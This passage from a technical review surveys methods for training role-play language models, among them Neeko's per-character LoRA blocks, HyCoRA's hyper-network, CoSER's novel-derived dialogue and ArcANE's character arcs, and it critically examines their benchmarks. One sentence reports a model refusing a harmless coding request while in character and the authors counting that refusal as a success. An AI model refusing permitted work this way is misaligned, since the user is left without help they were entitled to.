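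With the same teacher, larger learners scored higher on knowledge. The 72B model trained on data from the 1.8B model did about as well as the 7B model trained on its own data. Lu and colleagues present this as a success for weak teachers and conclude that a strong base model matters more than the fine-tuning data. That conclusion is still disputed.

The reported scores suggest that training data matter a good deal for a large model. The 72B model scored 4.92 for knowledge before any role-play training and 6.64 after teaching itself, while the self-taught 7B model scored 4.97. When the smallest model was its teacher, the 72B model learned to play a character but gained almost nothing in knowledge, possibly because it learned to give answers as thin or inaccurate as its teacher's.

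So a small model's own knowledge limits its performance, while a poor teacher can limit a large model's. Identity is easier to teach, perhaps because even a weak teacher can show a model how to speak in the first person and stay in character. RoleLLM's results are consistent with this.

### OpenCharacter and invented people

DITTO is of little use for a character a user has just invented, because the model's training data contained nothing about that character. *OpenCharacter* (2025), from Tencent AI Lab, addresses this case by training on many synthetic characters. It starts with Persona Hub, a collection of short descriptions of imaginary people, and uses a language model to expand them into full profiles.

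A larger model then produces the training answers in one of two ways. Suppose the character is a retired lighthouse keeper and the question is how to remove a wine stain. In response rewriting, the model rewrites an existing answer in the keeper's voice. In response generation, it receives only the question and the profile and writes a new answer. Rewriting should preserve more of the original advice, while generation gives the character more influence over the content.

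Unlike DITTO, OpenCharacter keeps the profile in the prompt during training, so the model learns to use a description, as CharacterGLM does. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the data. Their best model improved on Meta's chat version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and performed comparably to GPT-4o in role-playing dialogue.

It is not very surprising that such a small model could match GPT-4o here, because the profile supplies the facts about an invented character and the model mainly has to learn how to speak and behave as that character. Even DITTO's weakest teacher could improve that skill in other models. The result doesn't suggest that an 8B model would match GPT-4o at playing Edward III from his name alone.

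## Neeko and a separate adapter for each character

DITTO and OpenCharacter each use one set of weights for all characters, while Character-LLM trains a separate full model for each character. A copy of LLaMA 2 7B takes up about 13.5 GB, so eight characters need about 108 GB, and a large game may have thousands of characters.

A developer could instead train one model on all eight characters' scenes, but the characters' knowledge and manners of speaking might then mix. Later training the same weights on a ninth character could also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates overwrite what the model had learned about the first eight.

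To try to avoid both problems, *Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives each character a small adapter on top of one shared model. Its name comes from a character in the video game *League of Legends* who can turn into other characters.

### How a small adapter changes a large model

Neeko uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix, *W*₀, and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

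$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here *x* is the input vector, *h* is the output and α is a constant that scales the correction. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank *r* is 4, then *A* has 4 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces the 4,096 numbers in the input to four. *B* has 4,096 rows and 4 columns, and turns those four numbers into a correction for each output. Training starts with *B* set to zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

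*W*₀ has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 32,768, which is 512 times fewer. But the correction can depend on only four features of the input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task rarely needs more than a simple change of this kind. In their tests on several models, including GPT-3, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

The storage savings grow with the number of versions. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 TB, while one copy with 100 adapters would take up 354 GB.

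A developer can also add *BA* to *W*₀ before using the model, which then runs as fast as the original. To switch adapters, the program subtracts the old *BA* and adds the new one. Merging is awkward for a service where people talk to different characters at once, because the merged model can play only one of them. The service can instead keep the adapters separate and apply the right one to each conversation, which is somewhat slower.

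### Eight blocks in one adapter

Yu and colleagues trained Neeko on the Character-LLM scenes for eight of the nine characters and kept one back for later. They gave the adapter a total rank of 32 and divided it into eight blocks of rank 4, one for each character. Each block consists of four columns of *B* and the matching four rows of *A*. If Beethoven is the third character, his block is columns 9 to 12 of *B* and rows 9 to 12 of *A*.

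This works because the product of the two matrices is the sum of the products of their blocks:

$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{8} B_kA_k$$

Training on Beethoven's scenes changes only *B*₃ and *A*₃. When the model plays Beethoven, Neeko uses *B*₃*A*₃ and leaves out the other seven terms. In effect, Neeko stores eight separate LoRA adapters.

Yu and colleagues don't say which of the model's matrices they adapted, but their weight counts suggest an answer. LLaMA 2 7B has 32 layers. If Neeko adapts two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each layer, the number of weights in one block is

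$$32 \times 2 \times 4 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 2{,}097{,}152$$

All eight blocks would have about 16.8 million weights. The paper gives 2.3 million active weights and 17 million in total, and the small differences may come from the part that selects the block. The same calculation for a shared adapter of rank 8 gives 4.2 million, which matches the paper's figure exactly. The two matrices are probably the query and value matrices, which help determine how the model uses earlier words. PEFT's *Method comparison* lists these as the defaults in PEFT, the software library behind Neeko.

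### Finding the right character

Neeko also has to select which block to use. Most people will name the character they want, but Yu and colleagues want the model to handle requests that only describe the character too, such as a request for the evil wizard in *Harry Potter* who can talk to snakes.

A text encoder first turns every character's profile into a vector. When a request arrives, Neeko encodes it in the same way and finds the profile vector most similar to it, *e*ₖ. A gate then converts this vector into a weight for each block:

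$$w_k = \operatorname{softmax}(W_Ge_k)$$

Neeko learns the matrix *W*_G along with the blocks. The softmax function makes the eight weights positive and sum to 1. Neeko activates the block with the largest weight.

Each profile has only one block, so for a character Neeko has trained on, finding the profile largely determines which block to use. Yu and colleagues report that the gate chose the right block every time. That isn't a demanding test with characters as different as Newton and Voldemort, and they give no separate result for requests that don't name the character. They also warn that an imprecise profile could lead to errors. Choosing the wrong block would be serious, because the model could answer as Newton with weights trained on Caesar's life.

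### Adding a ninth character

Neeko has two ways to add a character. The first, fusion, needs a profile but no further training. The gate turns the new profile into weights for the existing blocks, and Neeko adds the blocks together in those proportions. For a new character *j*, the adapted matrix is

$$W_j = W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_{jk}B_kA_k$$

Suppose a developer adds Mozart, and the gate gives Beethoven's block a weight of 0.7 and splits the rest among the other characters. Mozart would get most of Beethoven's adjustments, which might help him talk about music. But he could also pick up Beethoven's memories, and the blocks would contain nothing about Mozart's own life.

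The second way, expansion, is for characters with plenty of scenes. Neeko adds a block and a new part of the gate, and trains both on the new character. The old blocks stay frozen, so training on Mozart can't change Beethoven's weights. Beethoven will give the same answers as before, provided the gate still selects his block.

### Small differences in quality

Yu and colleagues reused Character-LLM's questions and longer interviews. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria: the character's behaviour, speaking style, knowledge of the character, knowledge of the real world, avoiding hallucination, relevance and stability. The table gives the average of all seven scores and three of the individual ones.

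| System | Average | Speaking style | Knowledge of the character | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 chat, prompted | 5.35 | 5.40 | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 5.59 | 4.54 | 5.89 | 2.76 |
| Character-LLM | 5.62 | 4.71 | 5.75 | 2.99 |
| Shared adapter on LLaMA 2 | 5.54 | 5.00 | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| Neeko on LLaMA 2 | 5.61 | 4.96 | 5.68 | 3.17 |
| Shared adapter on ChatGLM | 5.65 | 5.21 | 5.59 | 3.67 |
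| Neeko on ChatGLM | 5.74 | 5.15 | 5.70 | 4.01 |

Neeko scores the same as Character-LLM and 0.07 higher than the shared adapter on LLaMA 2. Moving from LLaMA 2 to ChatGLM raised Neeko's average by 0.13, so the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between shared and separate adapters. The adapter comparison is also slightly uneven, because Neeko's blocks have four times as many weights in total as the shared adapter, although fewer are active at once.

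The judge is also weak. It received the same instruction as Character-LLM's judge to reward detailed answers, and its style scores are hard to trust. It gave the highest style scores to LLaMA 2 chat, which adds stage directions to its speech. In the interview that Yu and colleagues print, this model's Caesar adjusts his toga in four of his six replies and ends two of them with the same sentence about the fate of Rome.

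Separate blocks should help most when a model switches between characters. Yu and colleagues built 90 conversations of five rounds each and had the models change character from one round to the next. Neeko scored 5.87 and the shared adapter 5.83. If scores typically vary by about one point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, so the two methods are tied. The shared adapter seems to have kept the characters apart well, at least by this judge's scores. Prompting LLaMA 2 chat gave 5.67, and adding retrieval lowered that to 5.28. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier conversation, which stays in the prompt after the character changes.

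They then tested the character they had kept back:

| System | Average | Speaking style | Knowledge of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 chat, prompted | 5.53 | 6.02 | 4.94 |
| LLaMA 2 chat, with retrieval | 5.40 | 5.86 | 5.05 |
| Shared adapter, trained further | 5.48 | 4.46 | 5.55 |
| Neeko with fusion | 5.57 | 4.27 | 5.64 |
| Neeko with expansion | 5.62 | 4.83 | 5.61 |

Fusion did slightly better than expansion on knowledge of the character, even though the fused model had trained on none of the character's scenes. It must have relied on what LLaMA 2 had learned in pretraining or on information in its prompt. Either the new block taught the model few facts or the judge did not detect them. The fused model was worst on speaking style, as one would expect from a model that blends eight other characters.

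Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared adapter scored poorly because it had forgotten the earlier characters, which is an odd explanation for a low score on the new one. To show forgetting, they would have needed to test the first eight characters again after training on the ninth, and they report no such test. The case for separate blocks as a cure for forgetting therefore depends only on the design, which guarantees that old blocks stay the same.

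Human ratings provide the best evidence that separate blocks improve the answers. Three graduate students rated 328 answers about the new character without knowing which system had written them. They had the character's Wikipedia page open and had to give evidence for their scores. Neeko with expansion averaged about 4.75 over the three knowledge criteria, the shared adapter 4.48 and prompted LLaMA 2 chat 4.20. The gap between Neeko and the shared adapter is wider than in GPT-3.5's scores on the same criteria. But this result comes from 82 passages of conversation with one character, and the raters didn't see answers from Character-LLM or GPT-3.5.

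### A large difference in cost

Neeko's savings are much easier to see than any gain in quality. Yu and colleagues measured the training time on one Nvidia A100:

| System | Memory for eight characters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Character-LLM | 107.84 GB | 48.55 hours |
| Neeko | 13.55 GB | 2.01 hours |
| Shared adapter | 13.49 GB | 1.72 hours |

The memory figures differ because Character-LLM needs eight full copies of the model, while Neeko needs one copy and eight blocks. At four bytes per weight, a block takes up about 8 MB. By this calculation, a hundred characters would need about 1.35 TB with Character-LLM and just over 14 GB with Neeko.

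The training times need more caution. Character-LLM's figure comes to about six hours per character on one A100, which roughly agrees with the one hour on eight A100s that its developers reported. Neeko's comes to only 15 minutes. LoRA alone is unlikely to explain a 24-fold difference, since Hu and colleagues found that it made training GPT-3 only about 25 per cent faster.

The amount of training may also have differed. Yu and colleagues say they trained every system for ten epochs, but their settings for Neeko with expansion list 1,771 steps of eight examples. That is about 14,000 examples, or one pass through the scenes of all nine characters. If the settings list every step, Neeko was trained on each scene once and Character-LLM ten times. The saving would still be large, but much of it would come from less training.

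The results indicate that Neeko saves a lot of computing resources with a small difference in quality. Nearly all of the saving comes from LoRA, since a single shared adapter uses slightly fewer resources than Neeko. The practical advantage of separate blocks is that a developer can add, retrain or delete one character without changing the others.

Adapters don't reduce the computation needed for each reply, which still uses all seven billion weights of the base model. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026), designed with large populations of game characters in mind, instead shrinks the model for each character. It first selects the general requests for which the character's description has the most distinctive effect on the model's internal state. A larger model rewrites the answers to these requests in the character's voice. The method then learns which units it can remove from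 the smaller model's feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights, while the model still predicts the rewritten answers.

Kim and colleagues found that this preserved role-play much better than general methods of shrinking a model. On RoleBench, it lost up to 93.8 per cent less quality than the best of those methods. Developers of a busy game might prefer it, while a service with thousands of rarely used characters would probably save more with adapters.

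### HyCoRA's half-shared adapter

Separate adapters also have a disadvantage in training, because each of Neeko's blocks learns from only one character's examples. Beethoven and Caesar both need to answer the question, speak in the first person and keep to the subject, but each block has to learn these skills separately. *HyCoRA* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a part that all the characters share with a part specific to each.

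Their adapter has the usual two matrices. *B* is the same for every character, while *A* depends on who is speaking:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_{\text{shared}}A_{\text{character}}x$$

*A* determines which features of the input the adapter responds to, and *B* turns the resulting signals into changes in the model's output. A question about money might therefore produce different signals for a miser and a saint, even though both use the same *B*.

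HyCoRA generates each character's *A* with a hyper-network, a small neural network that outputs weights for another network, instead of storing a finished *A*. The hyper-network takes one learned vector for the character and another for the layer of the model, and outputs the matching *A*. Every character's examples help train the same hyper-network, so a character with little data can benefit from the others. Each additional character needs only one more vector.

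A hyper-network can easily become larger than the adapters it replaces. Suppose *A* has 32,768 entries and the hyper-network's last hidden layer has 512 numbers. Connecting each number to each entry would take 16.8 million weights. Yang and colleagues use LoRA's own trick and go through a narrower layer first. If that layer has 16 numbers, the connections need only about 530,000 weights. (These sizes are only for illustration.)

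The shared hyper-network could still end up generating much the same matrix for everyone. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues add a second loss that pulls each character's vector towards that character's own answers and away from other characters' answers. For example *i* in a training batch, it is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(c_i,\,t_p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\operatorname{sim}(c_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

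Here *c*ᵢ is the character's vector, *t*ⱼ is the vector for the answer in example *j*, and *P*(*i*) is the set of examples in the batch by the same character. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar answers. The loss is low when the character's vector is much closer to its own answers than to other characters' answers. Training begins without this second loss because the model's representations of the answers aren't informative yet. The loss's weight increases gradually later in training.

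### Sharing beats separation on RoleBench

Yang and colleagues tested HyCoRA on RoleBench, the dataset from RoleLLM. Because of the cost, they compared it with Neeko only on the five Chinese characters. The table gives Rouge-L scores for models based on Qwen2-7B. Rouge-L measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of a reference answer.

| Method | General requests | Questions about the character |
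|---|---|---|
| Independent adapters | 48.2 | 28.5 |
| Neeko | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| Shared adapter | 50.6 | 31.9 |
| HyCoRA | 51.2 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are plain averages of the five characters' scores. Averaged in the same way, HyCoRA's scores would be 50.9 and 31.7.

HyCoRA and the ordinary shared adapter both clearly beat the two methods with separate adapters, and HyCoRA is only slightly better than the shared adapter. The shared adapter's lead over separate ones contradicts the *Neeko* results, where separate blocks did slightly better. The data may explain the difference. In RoleBench, many characters answer the same general requests, so training on one character can help with others, whereas each of Character-LLM's characters has training scenes from a different life. Rouge-L scores also rise when a model learns how the reference answers usually sound, and a shared adapter is trained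 on more of them.

Across four base models, HyCoRA scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than the shared adapter on general requests and 0.1 to 0.9 points higher on questions about the character. The difference was bigger in Chinese when GPT-4 was the judge. With ChatGLM2 as the base model, HyCoRA won 56 per cent of the comparisons and the shared adapter won 36 per cent. In English, with LLaMA 2, HyCoRA won 36 per cent and the shared adapter won 32 per cent, but the shared adapter was one point ahead on knowledge of the character.

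That is a little disappointing, because a method for telling characters apart should be most useful when there are many of them, and RoleBench has 95 English-speaking characters. Yang and colleagues offer two reasons. Characters' answers resemble each other more as the number of characters grows, and HyCoRA identifies each character only by number, whereas the shared adapter gets a description in its prompt.

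HyCoRA has only slightly more weights to train than a single shared adapter. For five characters on Qwen2-7B, it has 22.3 million trainable weights, compared with 20.3 million for the shared adapter and 101.5 million for five independent adapters.

Yang and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the adapter. On general requests with ChatGLM2, HyCoRA scored 50.7, compared with 49.8 when *A* was shared and *B* was specific to the character, and 48.9 when both were specific. Yang and colleagues think a shared *A* may discard information that matters to a particular character before *B* can use it. *Beyond Profile* (2025) describes a system called CharLoRA that also shares *A*, but uses it to play one person in several kinds of task. The shared *A* holds the core of that person's character, and each task has its own *B*.

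The printed answers roughly show what a higher score means. When asked how many justices sit on the US Supreme Court, the shared adapter's Monkey King cheerfully answers nine. HyCoRA's Monkey King first explains that he knows only about immortals, demons and the human world, and then also answers nine. When a user asks the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger to write a program that checks for alphabetical order, both models refuse, and HyCoRA's version adds that he is not "some nerdy code monkey". Yang and colleagues present HyCoRA's refusal as a success because it suits the character.

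### Generating an adapter from a profile

HyCoRA identifies each character by a number, so it has no obvious way to play a new character without further training. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a hyper-network that takes a written profile instead, turns it into a vector and generates a complete LoRA adapter in one step. The method, Profile-to-PEFT, was designed to adapt a model to its users, but a character's profile can replace the user's.

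In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on characters, along with shared and separate adapters. They used Qwen2.5-7B and dialogue from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*, with six main characters from each. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the character's profile and how well it fitted the conversation.

| Method | Matches the profile | Fits the conversation |
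|---|---|---|
| No profile or adapter | 2.33 | 3.32 |
| Shared adapter | 2.27 | 3.43 |
| One adapter per character | 2.38 | 3.14 |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 2.40 | 3.41 |
| Detailed, updated profile in the prompt | 3.00 | 3.70 |

Separate adapters produced replies that matched the profile slightly better than a shared adapter's did but fitted the conversation less well. Yang and colleagues had this kind of trade-off in mind. The generated adapters avoided most of the loss in conversational fit.

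None of the adapters changed the model's results much, and putting the profile in the prompt worked much better. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the judge checked replies against the profile, which the prompted model could read directly. Tang and colleagues think too much detail is lost when the hyper-network compresses a profile into an adapter. The adapter does shorten the average prompt from 1,736 tokens to 372.

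## CoSER and ArcANE, trained on scenes from novels

ChatHaruhi took its scenes from a handful of novels, films and television series, but a language model wrote most of its training answers. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) processed hundreds of books automatically and trained its models on the characters' own conversations. Most of the team worked at Fudan University and the Chinese AI company StepFun.

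### From 771 books to 29,798 conversations

The team took the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads's list of the best books ever and obtained the text of 771, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *A Game of Thrones*. A program cut each book into chunks, mostly at chapter headings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read them in turn. If an episode broke off at the end of a chunk, the program carried it over to the next.

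Claude summarised the important episodes in each chunk and extracted their conversations. Every conversation has a description of the setting and a motive for each character, meaning what they feel and want as the scene begins. A message can combine speech, visible actions and private thoughts that the other characters don't see. A role called the environment covers crowds, weather and sudden events. In a second pass, Claude expanded the settings and motives without giving away what happens next. It also matched different names for the same person, such as Lord Snow and Jon Snow, and wrote the character profiles.

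This produced 29,798 conversations with 17,966 characters and 392,298 messages. That is an average of only about 22 messages per character, so the data can teach a model how to use a profile and a setting but not much about most characters' lives.

Wang and colleagues say that the speech always comes from the book, while Claude may infer thoughts and actions from the context. But they instructed Claude to write at least ten messages per conversation, to follow the original dialogue as far as possible, and to create dialogue where a passage had none. They also found that language models struggle to copy text exactly, so to recover the full text of an episode, they asked Claude for only the first and last sentences and matched these against the book. They don't describe a similar check on the dialogue.

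### Given-circumstance acting

The Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski trained actors to perform within the "given circumstances" of a scene, such as its setting and the character's past. Wang and colleagues borrow this idea to train and test role-play models.

Each conversation becomes one training example per character. The example contains the setting and the character's profile, followed by the conversation, and only that character's messages count towards the loss. A conversation between Elizabeth Bennet and her father therefore appears twice, once to train the model to write her messages and once to train it to write his.

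The instructions vary in wording and content so that the models can handle whatever a user provides. For example, about half include the other characters' profiles, and about half include a plot summary. The models also learn to play the environment and to predict who will speak next. Wang and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA 3.1 Instruct this way, adding an equal amount of general training data to preserve their other abilities.

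In the test, one model plays every character in a scene, for up to 20 turns. CoSER-70B chooses the next speaker and GPT-4o plays the environment. GPT-4o then acts as the judge, with the original conversation for comparison. It lists the flaws it finds and gives each a severity *v* from 1 to 5. For a conversation of *n* turns, the score is

$$s=100-5\sum_f v_f+1.5n$$

Suppose Elizabeth and her father talk for 12 turns. The judge decides that Mr Bennet is too tender (severity 3), that Elizabeth is too open about her feelings for Mr Darcy (4) and that one phrase is too modern (1). The severities add up to 8, so the score is 100 − 40 + 18 = 78. The 18 points compensate for length, because the judge finds more faults in longer conversations. In 1,200 simulations, each extra turn lowered the uncorrected score by about 1.6 points.

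The judge does this separately for human-likeness, fidelity to the character, quality of the storyline and consistency with the original storyline. The overall score is the average of the four.

### A judge and human raters disagree

The test set has 200 conversations from the last tenth of the books, which the team kept out of training. Human raters scored a sample of 60 on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | LLM judge | Human raters |
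|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 4.97 |
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 6.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 6.20 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.45 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 55.49 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 52.99 | 3.60 |

Training raised both LLaMA models by about 3.5 points. None of the scores is very high. In a 14-turn conversation, a score of 59 means that the flaws on each dimension add up to about 12 points of severity, equivalent to four moderate flaws.

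GPT-4o, used as the judge, scored itself slightly above CoSER-70B, while human raters scored CoSER-70B far higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's scores were biased towards its own writing. When they used DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as judges instead, both scored CoSER-70B above GPT-4o, though R1 gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the highest score.

The human result has weaknesses too. Three raters scored 20 scenes each, with no overlap. They could also see the original conversation, which may have favoured a model that writes like a novelist. CoSER-70B's dialogue was closer in wording to the original than GPT-4o's, scoring 10.1 against 5.9 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

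One scene from *A Dance with Dragons* may show what the raters liked. Queen Cersei has to walk through a jeering crowd as punishment. In the extracted version, her only spoken words are "Yes, septa", and the rest is thoughts and actions. GPT-4o's Cersei makes defiant speeches about being a lioness, and Claude's promises revenge. CoSER-70B's Cersei says nothing aloud and keeps her anger in her thoughts.

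Half of the test conversations came from books that the team had left out of training. CoSER-70B scored 60.75 on these and 57.37 on the rest. Every model did better on the unseen books, so those books were probably easier. CoSER-70B's gain over LLaMA 3.1 70B is therefore more informative than its raw score. It gained 3.8 points on unseen books and 3.3 on books used in training, so it had learned something more general than the contents of its training books. The smaller model's gain was 4.4 points on books used in training but only 2.6 on unseen ones. The unseen books were left out only of fine-tuning, and because they are famous, LLaMA's pretraining data may well have included them.

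CoSER-70B got 93.5 per cent of the questions right on LifeChoice, a multiple-choice test of the decisions that characters make in novels. LLaMA 3.1 70B got 86.5 per cent right and GPT-4o got 76.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the novels in LifeChoice were also in their training data.

### What the thoughts contribute

To measure the effect of inner thoughts, the team trained a version of each model without them. They tested the models with and without instructions to write down the character's thoughts. The judge never saw the thoughts, so they could raise the score only by improving what the characters said and did.

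| Model | Tested with thoughts | Tested without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 55.49 | 53.12 |
| CoSER-70B, trained without thoughts | 56.04 | 55.34 |
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 57.32 |

All three models scored higher when they wrote thoughts. In the first column, training on speech and actions alone seems to add almost nothing, but that comparison slightly disadvantages the middle model, which was not trained to write thoughts. In the second column, training on speech and actions adds 2.2 points, and including thoughts in the training data adds another 2.0. For the 8B model, the corresponding gains are 2.4 and 0.3.

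About half of the larger model's improvement therefore comes from the thoughts, which are also the least authentic part of the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novels often leave thoughts unstated and that Claude had to infer them from limited context.

### Does authentic dialogue make better training data?

Wang and colleagues argue that authentic dialogue makes better training data than synthetic dialogue. Their main evidence is that CoSER-70B beat the original LLaMA 3.1 70B, while Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a role-play model trained on synthetic dialogue, scored slightly below LLaMA 3.1 70B (54.74 against 55.49).

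This comparison can't settle the question. A different company, Boson AI, developed Higgs from the earlier Llama 3 with its own data and training method, and any of these differences could explain its score. The gap between Higgs and LLaMA 3.1 is also only 0.75 points, which is less than Higgs's score varied between runs.

The team also reports a much better test in an appendix. They trained two copies of LLaMA 3.1 8B on the same 200 scenes, one with the dialogue extracted from the books and the other with dialogue that GPT-4o had produced by acting out the scenes. On 100 new scenes, the first scored 55.3 and the second 54.7. Wang and colleagues count this as another win for authentic dialogue, but a difference of 0.6 in such a small test is close to a tie.

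DeepSeek-R1, judging without the originals for reference, gave the book dialogue 85.1 and GPT-4o's version 76.2, but very little of that advantage carried over to the trained model. Both versions used the same settings, profiles and motives from the books, so the books may be most useful as a source of detailed situations, and their exact words may matter less. A larger experiment might still find a benefit from the original dialogue, since this one used only 200 scenes, less than 1 per cent of the dataset.

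Authentic lines were more helpful when retrieved. Adding a related conversation from earlier in the book to the prompt raised CoSER-70B's score from 59.06 to 62.63, while adding raw text from the book made no difference. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 70B gained nothing from the retrieved conversation, so CoSER training may have taught CoSER-70B to use a character's earlier lines.

### Characters at a particular point in the story

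A CoSER profile describes a character's development throughout the book, except for the held-out ending, so the prompt for a scene from chapter 2 may include events from chapter 30. The judge can deduct points if a character mentions later events, but the profile makes that mistake easier to make.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this kind of error. Each character is placed at a particular moment in the story and asked about its events. Some questions concern future events the character can't know about yet. Others concern past events that the character either witnessed or missed, and some contain a false premise. The test has about 11,000 questions set at 219 points in time. Ahn and colleagues tested only prompted models, because training one for every point would be impractical. Character-LLM, for example, would need a separate set of scenes and a separate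 full model for each stage of Harry Potter's life.

Characters' values and relationships change too. Suppose a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry for help. The Harry of the first book would refuse, but by the fifth he has become more forgiving and might agree. A model playing the younger Harry could avoid every spoiler and still answer as the older one would.

*ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a test and training data built around such changes. A language model reads a novel chapter by chapter and divides each character's development into arcs. Each arc follows one change, such as Harry's move from punishing people to forgiving them, through several phases, each with its own range of chapters. ArcANE covers 570 arcs for 87 characters in 19 novels. For the five main test novels, people who had read the book checked the arcs and accepted 205 of 223.

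For each arc, a language model writes situations and asks how the character would respond in every phase. One situation puts Anna Karenina at a harvest supper where two households are quarrelling over a strip of meadow. The early Anna steps between the benches and proposes that they share it. In the next phase, when she is hiding an attachment, she lowers her eyes and offers a mild compromise, careful not to look at the man she favours for too long. The situations come in three kinds:

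- scenes from the novel
- new situations in the novel's world
- situations in another time and place, like Anna's harvest supper

### Learning from a near miss

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 12 other novels. They began with supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-5.4-mini, which had been given the correct answer for each phase.

ArcANE followed this with preference training, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *CharacterBench* also applied to CharacterGLM. DPO usually pairs a good answer to a prompt with a bad one. In ArcANE's 14,671 pairs, both answers suit the character, but the rejected one belongs to a neighbouring phase.

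Don Quixote shows why this might help. Near the end of the novel he repents of his knight-errantry but keeps his chivalrous manner. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the correct answer, and much of that answer is the manner he has in every phase. The model can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by imitating the manner and ignoring the repentance. The supervised model's Don Quixote kept up his knightly pose throughout.

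The DPO loss depends only on the difference between Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, the changes in the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since DPO began. If the model becomes more chivalrous in general, both answers become more likely, and the loss doesn't change if Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ rise by the same amount. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn how the character's phases differ. After this training, Don Quixote dropped his chivalrous pose in his last phase and talked about coming home to his family.

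DPO also has a weakness: its loss can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the preferred answer, because only the difference between the changes in the two answers' log probabilities counts. Suppose the scaling constant β is 0.1, and the log probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 while that of the rejected answer falls by 21. The difference is 20, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13.

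### What preference training changed

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 100 against the reference answer for that phase. It also scored whether a model's answers changed in the right way from one phase to the next. The prompts for all the models in the table included the character's arc up to the current phase. The first three columns average the judge's four scores.

| Model | Scenes from the novel | New situations in its world | Another time and place | Overall |
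|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 53.0 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| ArcANE-32B, supervised | 59.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| ArcANE-32B, after DPO | 55.4 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.3 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 62.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. DPO helped in new situations but made the model worse at scenes from the novel. Song and colleagues plausibly suggest that a character in an actual scene may have few options, so the right answers for neighbouring phases can be almost the same, yet DPO still trains the model to make them different.

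Song and colleagues say in their introduction that ArcANE-32B surpasses DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the held-out test set. After DPO, ArcANE-32B outscored DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two little-known Victorian novels, 65.2 to 60.6, but not on the five main test novels.

The trained model still needs the arc in its prompt, as its score fell from 60.4 to 49.9 when it was given only the character's name and the chapter. In a smaller test, the untrained Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did nearly as well with just the name of each arc and the current phase as with full descriptions, though the prompt was about 40 times shorter. The DPO model got only about half the benefit from this short version, probably because it had trained on full descriptions.

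Song and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored them against the reference. Training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. On the novels with complete results, the overall score rose from 60.2 to 68.2, and the model regained the performance it had lost on scenes from the novel.

Because the reward covered one phase at a time, the model got better at each phase without clearly getting better at the change between them. Scores for individual answers rose by about 9 points under all three judges. The score for progression across phases rose by 5.7 points under the main judge but fell by 5.0 and 5.8 under the other two.

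A more basic problem is that the arcs and the reference answers come from the same pipeline. A model with the arc in its prompt is given an interpretation of the character that also shaped the reference answers. If that interpretation is wrong, the model scores higher for repeating the mistake. The human checks on the arcs reduce this risk. Readers in a small blind study of Ron Weasley also judged all 15 reference answers they saw to be defensible. They preferred answers written with the arc to those written without it in 7 of the 11 cases where a majority agreed, which is too few to show a real preference.

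CoSER-70B scored 41.0 on this test with the arc in its prompt, below the much smaller Qwen3-8B at 43.1. Song and colleagues didn't test the LLaMA models CoSER was built on, so the low score could be due to the older base model or to CoSER's training.

### Choosing the next action

*ACTOR*, a later paper, makes that comparison with the base model. It extracts what characters do as well as what they say from 143 literary works. Each action comes with the thought behind it and what the character observes afterwards. *ACTOR* puts the actions in the order they happen in the story, correcting for flashbacks, whereas ArcANE follows chapter order. It also updates a character's profile whenever a major decision has a lasting effect on them.

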